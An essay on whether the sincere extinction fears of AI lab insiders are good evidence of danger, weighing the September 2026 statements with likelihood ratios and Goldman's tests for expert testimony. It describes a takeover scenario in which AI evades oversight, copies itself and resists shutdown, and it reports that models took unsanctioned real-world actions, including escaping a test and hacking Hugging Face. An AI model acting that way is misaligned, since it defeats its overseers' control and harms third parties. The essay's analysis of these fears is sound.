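# Are the sincere fears of AI lab insiders good evidence of how dangerous AI is?

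## What AI lab insiders fear, and when a belief counts as evidence

Some current and former employees of frontier labs believe that the most capable AI systems could soon kill every human being. Frontier labs are the companies that train these systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Insiders have voiced this fear in public since at least 2023, and a burst of such statements reached a mass audience in September 2026. Insiders can see things that the public cannot, including unreleased models. But they also chose this work, are paid for it and spend their days among colleagues who may share the fear. So even if they are all sincere, it is an open question how much their fear should influence what other people believe.

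### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the rest of the post, in which Coxon denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press admit in private that they are afraid. In the longer thread, most of which NDTV printed, he also explained why the work continues. He said that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but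 feel bound to get there first because they trust no one else to act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half, according to the time stamps on the posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.) "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

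Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, joined in the same night, in a personal capacity, and gave a fuller argument than the others. He wrote that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they want, the way they can with ordinary software. Their methods can nudge it towards better behaviour, but none can robustly align it. Insofar as a plan exists, he wrote, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's AIs. He added that concern generally rises with seniority, and that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals.

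More people spoke out over the next two days. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to estimate the chance of literal extinction but called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the sentiment was common among peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high". An Anthropic spokesperson told the press that the company had always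 been open about "unprecedented risks" and, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development.

Little of this was new. Jan Leike had left OpenAI in May 2024 with a post that Lichtenberg calls nearly identical to Coxon's, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since the American public had turned against data centres in the months before Coxon's post. The larger audience is no reason to think Coxon more credible than the people who had warned earlier.

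### What they are afraid of

The feared sequence starts when AI systems design better AI systems (recursive self-improvement) and become too capable for anyone to check what goals they are pursuing. A system whose goals differ from its makers' could then evade oversight, copy itself, resist shutdown, and gather power and resources until people could no longer stop it. It might kill them, deliberately or not, with an engineered disease or by wrecking the infrastructure they depend on.

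The September statements were mostly about loss of control, though Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists a second route to catastrophe, in which people use powerful AI as a weapon. Hubinger made this focus explicit in a follow-up quoted by NDTV, saying that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is superintelligence that arises from self-improvement. So the fear concerns machines that nobody has yet seen, inside the labs or outside them, though insiders have seen possible precursors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that during the summer of 2026 models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Whether such incidents point towards extinction is a matter of judgement,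 and outsiders have to decide whether to trust the insiders' judgement.

The statements also differ more than the headlines suggested. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, then about four years away, while Hubinger's 10% covers ten years. Marks wrote of the next few years, and of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which includes more than everyone dying. People in the field call all such estimates p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Axios notes that some speakers include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, while others do not. At the extremes, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, gives 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks such a disaster is much less likely than nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, gives 10%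 to 20% and says that anyone who offers such a figure is "just giving you their gut feeling".

### Sincere, accurate, informative

In most arguments about these statements, people mix up three questions: whether the insiders mean what they say, whether they are right, and whether their belief gives other people a reason to share it.

Public argument has mostly been about whether the insiders are sincere. Critics charge that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would suit the dominant firms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers several versions of this charge and rejects them all. It is reasonable to grant that most insiders believe what they say. VandeHei and Allen had been talking with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". Coxon left Anthropic two months before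 any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Accepting that the insiders are sincere settles less than either side tends to assume. Coxon's best-known sentence is a claim about what people in the industry believe, and when Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, he first confirmed that colleagues do believe it. That is good evidence of their sincerity, but the belief could still be wrong, and more confirmations of the same kind would not make that less likely.

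Most insiders assert a probability, which is accurate if a careful, well-informed judge, considering everything that could be known at the time, would give roughly the same figure. Someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster by 2036 has not been refuted if everyone is alive then, because they thought survival was nine times as likely as disaster.

The third question is also separate, as an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) shows. It comes from *Experts*, an article on how laypeople can judge which experts to trust. Someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a voice nearby describing the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to accept the descriptions, but then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The speaker may believe every word and may even, by luck, be right about the last car, but the descriptions no longer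 give the listener any reason to think so. AI lab insiders have at least some view of what they describe, but the example shows that testimony can be sincere and even true without giving the listener any reason to believe it.

### The likelihood ratio

VandeHei and Allen wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but that it seemed reckless not to take them seriously, given that insiders see unreleased models. Both can be true, because testimony that no one can check directly may still shift a reasonable person's opinion. Probability theory gives a rule for how much it should.

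An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, the observation should change nobody's mind. Goldman applies the same ratio to experts, treating an expert's belief as the observation.

Suppose an outsider gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that a well-informed estimate of the risk from AI would be high, say at or above Hubinger's 10% within a decade. The first 10% is the outsider's confidence in the hypothesis, and the second is a probability of disaster. Suppose also that insiders would voice fear with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.5.

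Suppose that ten of a hundred new technologies would alarm a well-informed judge. The builders voice fear about nine of those ten and about 54 (60%) of the other ninety. Of the 63 technologies whose builders voice fear, nine would alarm the judge, so hearing that fear raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

If the second figure is 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the builders of the ninety less dangerous technologies voice fear about only nine of them. Eighteen technologies then have frightened builders, the fear is warranted for nine of them, and the outsider's estimate rises from 10% to 50%. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 9. The table gives these two cases and two more, along with what the outsider should conclude in each case if the insiders voice no fear.

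| Chance that insiders voice fear if a well-informed estimate would not be high | Likelihood ratio | They voice fear: 10% becomes | They voice none: 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 50% | 1.2% |

Readers can use the last column to check their own reasoning. Anyone who treats the insiders' alarm as strong evidence of danger has to accept that their calm would have been evidence of safety. Anyone who would have dismissed that calm as the complacency of people with shares to sell must adjust the figures to reflect this, which will usually lower the ratio.

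To turn these percentages into an estimate of the risk, the outsider has to estimate the risk both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. If those figures are 10% and, purely for illustration, 0.1%, the outsider starts with an overall risk of about 1.1%. A ratio of 1.5 raises it to about 1.5%, and a ratio of 9 raises it to about 5%. Even testimony that deserves a great deal of weight can leave a reasonable listener with an estimate well below the insiders' own, but that estimate can still be one that would be intolerable in aviation or medicine.

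The result in the example depends mostly on the second figure, the chance that insiders would sound like this even if the danger were modest. If the warnings were advertising, the companies would issue them whether or not the danger was great, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the warnings would be nearly worthless as evidence. Sincerity rules out advertising, but honest people might still sound like this for other reasons even if the danger were modest.

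If a lab mostly attracts people who already feared AI, they would sincerely voice fear whether the danger was great or small. The same goes for a researcher who picked up the opinion from respected colleagues and never tested it, or one whose career makes more sense if AI is the most important and dangerous technology in history. But insiders' knowledge can make their fear better evidence. If they see internal results that would have reassured them had the danger been small, they would be less likely to voice fear in that case, so the fear they do voice is some evidence of danger. The value of their testimony therefore depends on selection, motive, conformity and knowledge, and confirming that they are sincere does not help assess any of these.

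The first figure, 0.9, is also debatable because it assumes that insiders would nearly always speak up if the danger were great. People with salaries, shares and friends at a company may not. Their silence would change how we should interpret the fears that do become public, and Coxon's remark about what executives say in private suggests that some insiders do stay silent in public.

A low ratio also doesn't show that AI is safe. In the table's first row, where the fear carries no information, the outsider's estimate stays at 10%. Someone who ignores the insiders altogether still has to judge the danger from the other evidence.

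### Goldman's five tests

Nobody can look up the probabilities in the example, so an outsider has to estimate them from what is visible. Goldman's article considers the general problem of a layperson who faces two disagreeing experts and has no opinions in the field that he feels entitled to rely on. Anyone who hears Hinton call a 10% chance of extinction reasonable and then hears LeCun dismiss the whole idea is in much the same position. Goldman names five kinds of evidence such a person might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals (including formal credentials) by people qualified to judge the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He does not claim the list is complete.

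Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a layperson can't check. But a layperson can still see whether each side answers the other's objections. If one side answers them all and the other doesn't, that is some sign that the first side knows more, though Goldman warns that quick and polished delivery is a poor guide.

The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, worked through the arguments in public. Gowers, who says he is no expert on AI risk, had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He sorts the debate into layers, with first thoughts at the bottom, then the usual replies, then the replies to those. His main objection had been that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. He came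 to see that his objections belonged to the bottom layer and that people who know the subject had answered them long ago. His reading removed some bad reasons for ignoring the risk, but it did not give him a numerical estimate of it, and he still felt far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

When insiders' reasons are public, an outsider can weigh them directly, and should not count them again because clever people find them convincing. The insiders' belief adds evidence only if it rests on something the outsider has not already considered, such as unpublished results or a practised feel for how models behave. Most of the September posts gave conclusions and few reasons. Marks's thread is the main exception, but much of it rests on facts that were already in the newspapers, such as the summer's break-outs.

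Goldman spends much of the article explaining why agreement from other experts is a misleading test, though it seems the easiest to apply. If a guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Even when experts are less dependent on each other, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Researchers who work in the same few buildings and answer the same thread within three days may or may not meet this condition.

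Goldman treats credentials as indirect agreement, since the people who award them are vouching that the holder has mastered what they themselves accept. A credential's value depends on the field in which it was earned. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a substantial stock of true beliefs about a subject, more than most people have, and the skill to apply it to new questions. Three years of pretraining research may well make someone an expert on how models learn. Whether humanity would survive a superintelligence is also a question about security, biology, politics and war, and no profession tests people on it. Hubinger's job title shows that Anthropic trusts him to run its alignment research, but it isn't a qualification in forecasting extinction.

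Laypeople can often discover an expert's interests and biases more easily than anything else about the expert. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can appear without anyone lying. Goldman says bias can leave opinions "less likely to be accurate even if sincere", and he thinks bias that runs through a whole research community is the most serious kind, because an outsider who asks other members for a second opinion will meet the same bias again. A field may, for instance, habitually overstate its findings to attract funds. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so the interests are clearly large. It is much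 less clear in which direction they bias insiders. Drug company sponsorship went with more favourable conclusions about the drugs, and if AI is similar, insiders' bias should run towards reassurance.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get, because a claim that laypeople can't assess at one time may be easy for them to check later. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If an expert keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can see that the expert must know something without understanding how the expert does it. This method can't do much to test forecasts of human extinction. Nobody would be left to score a correct one, and a decade of survival fits a 10% forecast nearly as well as a forecast of zero. Outsiders can only score insiders on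 related questions whose answers are now known, such as how fast AI would improve and what it would be able to do by a given date.

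## The view that outsiders should believe the insiders

Elon Musk, who runs an AI company himself, told a podcast in mid-September 2026 that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI say their models are very dangerous, "I think we should believe them." Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes the remark sceptically and sees no real sign that Anthropic is reining in its own development. But people reason as Musk does in ordinary life. If the engineers who built a bridge say it may fall, most people stay off it, provided they can rule out that the engineers are lying.

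Alexander argues that the warnings about AI are not a corporate plot, for three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, company leaders voiced the fear before they had companies to promote, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Other defenders of the insiders add that people who know more about the technology worry more, and that some have risked their own money to speak. All this makes a strong case that the insiders mean what they say, but a weaker case that they are right.

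### Experts outside the companies

Alexander cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points to the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning the public in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, and he is the only one of the three who runs an AI company, which Alexander says is worth $3 billion. If owning such a company produced the fear, one would expect LeCun to be worried and the other two not to be.

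Bengio is a better example than Hinton of an outsider who agrees with the insiders. Hinton had spent a decade at Google, so Alexander's statement that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company is true of him only after he resigned. Because Hinton is a former insider, his agreement with other insiders is not an outside check on them.

Alexander's list of people who left the companies has a similar problem. It includes Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit and later gave even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level. But Christiano was back at OpenAI by the time Alexander's essay appeared. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, notes that Christiano joined shortly after Coxon's resignation, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano backed Coxon's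 warning. Bengio and the academics in the survey still show that people can hold this fear without a salary from a lab.

Alexander's argument, though, gives a reason to listen to AI experts in general and hardly any reason to give insiders extra weight. He concludes that people at AI companies are "no more likely to raise the alarm" than those who never worked at one or have since quit. If so, working inside makes no visible difference to how worried an expert is. Someone who already knows that many academics are afraid then learns little from hearing that lab employees are too, except that whatever the employees have seen in private has not reassured them.

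### What Amodei said before Anthropic existed

According to Alexander, the leaders who now warn about AI were "giving the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". His main example is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose warnings he traces back to a discussion in October 2013. That was eight years before Anthropic was founded, which suggests that the warnings did not begin as a sales pitch for the company.

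The record starts earlier than Alexander thinks. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, called Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to ask whether the Singularity Institute was doing useful work. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group that did most to develop the case for AI extinction risk. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei was also on the call. In the paraphrased transcript edited by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Amodei replies that "there may or may not be a bomb", and that trying to defuse it might set it off. He thought the most likely outcome was that the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI wouldn't apply to what happened.

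By October 2013 Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He and Karnofsky argued at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Amodei was on the sceptical side of most of the disagreements listed for him in the published summary (MIRI, 2014). Yudkowsky described an AI that aims at smiles instead of happiness and ends up tiling the universe with smiley faces. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, found this kind of failure implausible. They also expected that examining the internal state of an AI that only answers questions would not be too hard. In the transcript released with the summary, Amodei suggests that many AIs capable of ending the world would first fail because they had misunderstood the world, so safety and competence might partly go together. But he also proposed precautions, and he singled out one design as dangerous, a system that takes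 people's reactions to its answers into account when it plans.

Amodei now gives different warnings. In the September 2026 essay that Legum describes, he called on the industry to slow down because AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within six to twelve months.

The evidence from 2017 is closer to what Alexander needs. Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he mainly worked on safety, on a team that so far consisted of himself and Christiano. He worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of labs that might avert such a race. In the New Yorker's account, which Alexander quotes, Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how OpenAI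 could raise more money and win. Amodei went on to lead a faction that argued for more caution and, Alexander says, usually lost. Arguments that someone makes to colleagues, and keeps losing, are better evidence of sincerity than anything said on a podcast, because customers and investors don't hear them.

So Alexander is right that Amodei did not make up his concern to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But a fear that someone formed before seeing any advanced model cannot have come from seeing one. If Amodei had believed in 2011 everything he believes today, his years in the labs would add to his testimony only that he saw nothing there that changed his mind. His testimony may be worth more than that, because he began as a doubter and became more worried. The behaviour of the systems he helped to build could have caused that change, but so could arguments that anyone can read or the views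 of the people around him, and we can't tell which from the early record.

### Would a plot make sense?

An employee of a frontier lab, writing in an online discussion, gave some reasons to think that talking about extinction as a plot to win business would be foolish. The employee argued that if such talk were good for business, Meta would be doing it too, and Meta hardly mentions the subject. The labs that raise it most are also the most willing to take expensive steps against it, such as hiring many safety researchers and supporting regulation that the rest of the industry opposes. The employee added that executives tend to talk about extinction when their company is a small research group and go quiet as commercial pressure grows, while junior staff, whose words get less scrutiny, keep talking about it.

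That last pattern did not hold in 2026. Alexander himself describes the companies' recent warnings as more dire than before, and Amodei published his essay after Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing. The other two points still count against a deliberate plot, but they count less against the possibility that honest people drift, without any plan, towards beliefs that suit their employer.

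The employee also claimed that people who know more about the technology generally get more worried, which would matter more if true. Marks said something similar about seniority. Fear that rises with knowledge is roughly what one would expect if the danger were real, and it would be hard to explain as a beginner's mistake. But these are two insiders' impressions of their colleagues, and senior staff differ from junior staff in more than knowledge. They have also stayed longer, and perhaps worried people are more inclined to stay.

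The claim also fits badly with Alexander's. If knowledge makes people worry, and insiders know more than academics, then insiders should be more worried than academics, but Alexander says they are not. Both claims could still be right, but anyone who uses both needs to explain how. Perhaps the knowledge that matters is public, in which case outsiders can examine it for themselves. Or perhaps insiders have seen worse things but their salaries and shares make them less worried, in which case outsiders should be more alarmed than the insiders sound.

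### What three people gave up

Anyone can say they are afraid, so defenders of the insiders point to people who made sacrifices to say it. An act is a costly signal of a belief if it requires a sacrifice that would not be worth making for someone who did not hold the belief. Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon are the usual examples, and their sacrifices were very different.

Hinton was 75 when he resigned from Google, an age when many people have already retired. Axios notes that the Google researchers who have resigned over safety did so after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested (become theirs to keep), and this probably applies to Hinton too. The money he gave up by resigning is therefore weak evidence that his fears are sincere. Announcing that his life's work could destroy humanity may be a larger sacrifice for a scientist of his standing, but Bengio did much the same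 without having a lab job to leave.

Kokotajlo took the greatest known financial risk. He left OpenAI in April 2024 after, in his words, "losing confidence" that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, or AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks. Departing employees who didn't promise never to disparage the company risked losing their vested equity, and Kokotajlo refused to sign. Alexander estimates that he had $2 million at stake. *OpenAI exodus*, a contemporary account of the departures, puts the amount at 85% of his family's net worth and describes it as lost.

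By OpenAI's account, Kokotajlo kept his equity after all. Once the terms became public, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it, as Getahun reported for Business Insider. OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. This hardly weakens the evidence of how strongly Kokotajlo held his view, because he expected to lose the equity when he refused to sign, and he had every reason to think the threat was real.

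It is harder to estimate how much money Coxon gave up. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that stock there starts to vest after six. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026), a sceptical newsletter article, says he was there for about six weeks, "or at most a few months". Either way, he left with no Anthropic equity. Alexander thinks he likely gave up millions of dollars, but Axios gives no figure, and the size of his grant is not public.

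The "millions" he gave up also combine stock that was about to vest with stock he would have had to stay for years to earn. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had promised him $4 million in stock, vesting evenly over four years. He would have received the first $500,000 by staying two more months, but the remaining $3.5 million only by staying another three and a half years. Most of what he gave up would then be future pay, which anyone who leaves a well-paid job gives up, and people leave such jobs for many reasons.

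The two months are more telling. Coxon feared a catastrophe by the end of the decade, so he could have waited until November, collected the first instalment and posted the same thread. Because he didn't wait, he could tell Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." That is true of Anthropic, but he still holds equity in OpenAI, and it is unclear whether his warning makes that equity more or less valuable.

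### What a sacrifice can prove

When a person makes a sacrifice to express a belief, outsiders get better evidence of what that person believes. How much this changes an outsider's view of the danger depends on how reliably the belief reflects the danger, which the sacrifice doesn't affect.

Insincere statements limit how much outsiders can learn from the fears insiders voice. The earlier example used probabilities of 0.9 if a well-informed estimate of the risk would be high and 0.6 if it would not. Suppose these are the chances that an insider sincerely holds the fear, and that half of the insiders who don't hold it would voice it anyway because it helps the company. Then an insider voices fear with probability 0.95 in the first case (0.9 plus half of 0.1) and 0.8 in the second (0.6 plus half of 0.4). The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so an outsider who started with a 10% chance that the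 estimate would be high moves to about 12%.

Suppose the insider now does something that only a true believer would do, and that believers are equally likely to do it whether or not the danger is great. This rules out pretenders and returns the ratio to the earlier 1.5, but no sacrifice, however large, can raise it further. The outsider is now certain that the insider is sincere, but their estimate of the probability that the danger is great has risen only from the original 10% to about 14%.

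A defender of the insiders can object that people check their beliefs more carefully when they have a lot to lose. Someone about to risk most of the family's savings has a strong reason to ask whether the fear is justified, and some would decide that it isn't and keep quiet. Those who go ahead would then be right more often than those who merely talk. The objection is fair, and the ratio could rise somewhat above 1.5. But careful thought helps only so much when the evidence is thin, and someone who has been convinced for years may use the effort to decide what to do about the belief instead of testing it again.

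It also matters which belief the sacrifice supports. Kokotajlo's stated reason was about OpenAI's conduct. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what would happen later, since a company under pressure to race will "cut corners". He also thought that the talk inside sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He saw the pressure himself, but the disaster is his forecast of where it leads, and his lost equity shows only that he takes the forecast seriously.

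Critics often ask why the insiders who stay don't quit if they are so frightened. Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) disputes the assumption that the only ethical course is to stop work unilaterally and raise awareness, which he calls SURA. He argues that if nobody can stop the race, survival may depend on careful companies being in front, spending their lead on alignment research at the last moment, and having good people to do it. Goedecke adds that many researchers think the first lab to build superintelligence will be able to stop everyone else, and that humanity will need an aligned superintelligence to survive in the long run. A person who believes this has a reason to stay, or even to join. Christiano joined OpenAI citing "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. So staying doesn't show that someone is insincere. But if the same fear leads one researcher to resign and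 another to join, outsiders can't infer much about the size of the danger from either decision.

### Sincere, and possibly wrong

Goedecke, a programmer who has followed these debates all his adult life, believes the insiders are sincere but does not believe their conclusion. He is exasperated by people who treat the fear as a publicity stunt. Yudkowsky was already arguing in print in 2008 that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. The people who share this fear spent two decades explaining what they believed and why, when most of it sounded like science fiction. Goedecke writes that they have "earned the right to be treated as sincere".

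He then declines to join them. He admits that the behaviour of current AI agents seems to confirm many of the early worries. But he finds today's language models much more humanlike than the alien minds in the old scenarios, and the whole idea still seems to him too silly to believe. His general rule is to go with a strong intuition when it conflicts with a convincing-sounding argument.

That rule is a poor guide to new technology, because people's intuitions about what is silly formed before the technology existed. Goedecke's remark about human-like models is a better objection. The fear took shape when people imagined AI as a ruthless optimiser written from scratch, like the one in Yudkowsky's smiley-face story, but the systems that arrived learned from human writing. If believers stayed just as confident through such a change, that would suggest their confidence did not come from the technology.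 If they revised the argument in detail as the systems developed, their fear deserves more weight. Goedecke does not say which happened, and the answer may vary from person to person.

His essay is also weaker evidence of how many AI researchers are afraid than its title suggests. He explains in a footnote that he uses "AI researcher" as a rough synonym for someone who thinks there is a chance that AI kills everyone, so the AI researchers he describes hold the fear by definition. He does establish that these people have held it for a long time and for reasons they have published. An outsider can read those reasons and, like Goedecke, find them sincere but unconvincing.

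## The view that the fear is sincere but tells outsiders little

Goedecke rejected the insiders' conclusion mostly on instinct. Other writers who accept that the insiders are sincere have given reasons to discount their beliefs, most of them about where those beliefs come from.

### What Coxon told CNN

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon left Anthropic because he was truly worried, and that Hubinger wrote in good faith. But Ball is disturbed that journalists hardly asked how either man knew. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI model that had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything more. Ball writes that he could have made up the same story himself, because "there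 was no 'inside knowledge' involved".

The dates support him. The break-out happened at OpenAI during the summer, when Coxon had probably already moved to Anthropic. Ball also cites Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist outside the labs, who blames the incident on OpenAI's poor security. She points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She and Coxon disagree about what a widely reported event means, and his three years of pretraining research don't obviously make him the better judge.

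Still, a television interview is a poor guide to what someone knows. A guest may choose an example that viewers have heard of, and former employees may have promised to keep company secrets. Ball shows that CNN's viewers learned no inside information, but Coxon's fear may still be based on some.

Ball also makes a stronger claim, that working in the industry makes people less reliable on this subject. He partly explains why in an article the following month, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He writes that the technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. People who believe this think their own work is extraordinary, so they will expect AI to be extraordinarily dangerous. They will also expect miracles from it, and Ball's example is Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose forecast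 that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade dismays people who develop drugs.

If insiders overrate AI in general, they will overrate both what it can cure and what it can destroy, and they will be afraid whether the danger is great or small. That would push the likelihood ratio towards 1. But Ball's explanation works only if insiders have overrated AI. He claims in his September article that most of insiders' predictions have been wrong, while Bregman (2026) argues in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that the people who warned of catastrophe have been right for ten years.

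### What a lab employee can testify to

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, viewed Coxon's thread more favorably. Marcus (2026) first wrote, in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but gave a plausible firsthand view of how people think at two leading labs. The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against falsehoods about his career and complained that the media rarely separate what Coxon is in a position to know from what lies outside his expertise.

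Marcus accepts Coxon's account of what his colleagues think, and adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said something similar. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki had published a post about his concerns for humanity the same week. But Marcus sees less reason to believe that people at these companies understand how the world works outside their technical field.

Marcus's main example is the last step in the argument that AI will cause human extinction. Even if machines became superintelligent and wanted to take over, neither of which he thinks is true today, someone would still have to explain how that would kill every human. He says he has never seen anyone in the movement address this with sophistication, and that people who are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

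This step can greatly change the final estimate. Suppose an insider gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, a 50% chance that it then turns against people, and a 40% chance that it manages to kill them all. These multiply to 10%. A critic who accepts the first two figures but puts the last at 4% arrives at 1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten even though they agree about everything that working in a lab could teach them.

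A believer can reply that one can predict a chess engine will beat a club player without knowing the winning moves. This is a serious argument, but anyone can make it, and it is no stronger when it comes from someone who works at Anthropic.

Marcus's distinction also shows which parts of the September statements deserve the most trust. Hubinger's 10% probability of extinction, which made the headlines, depends on much that he hasn't studied. But he also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Outsiders have good reason to believe this, because he leads alignment science there, few people could know it better, and it doesn't make his own department look good. The missing plan is better evidence than his 10% estimate, though it doesn't justify any particular probability of disaster, since someone may still find a plan in time or the problem may turn out to be easier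 than it looks.

### A percentage without a method

Ball says that Hubinger's number "seems plucked out of thin air". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She writes that nobody has measured or calculated anything, so only a well-known expert's reputation supports the figure they give. She reports that Sam Altman says only that his figure is above zero, Dario Amodei's is 10% to 25%, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives more than 80%.

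Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* (2026), attributes the numbers to a Silicon Valley habit. Investors there fund ten groups of young people with absurd-sounding plans because one might succeed, and Marshall thinks the same thinking leads people to put odds on things they have no framework for estimating. He doesn't conclude that people should laugh the warnings off.

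The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made this complaint in detail. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. An insurer can point to the accident records of similar drivers, but a forecaster of extinction by AI has nothing similar. Past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.

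A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, even though nobody has observed one, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases. No one has such a model for AI, so forecasts of extinction depend on the forecaster's judgement. People sometimes trust that judgement because the forecaster has a good record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction.

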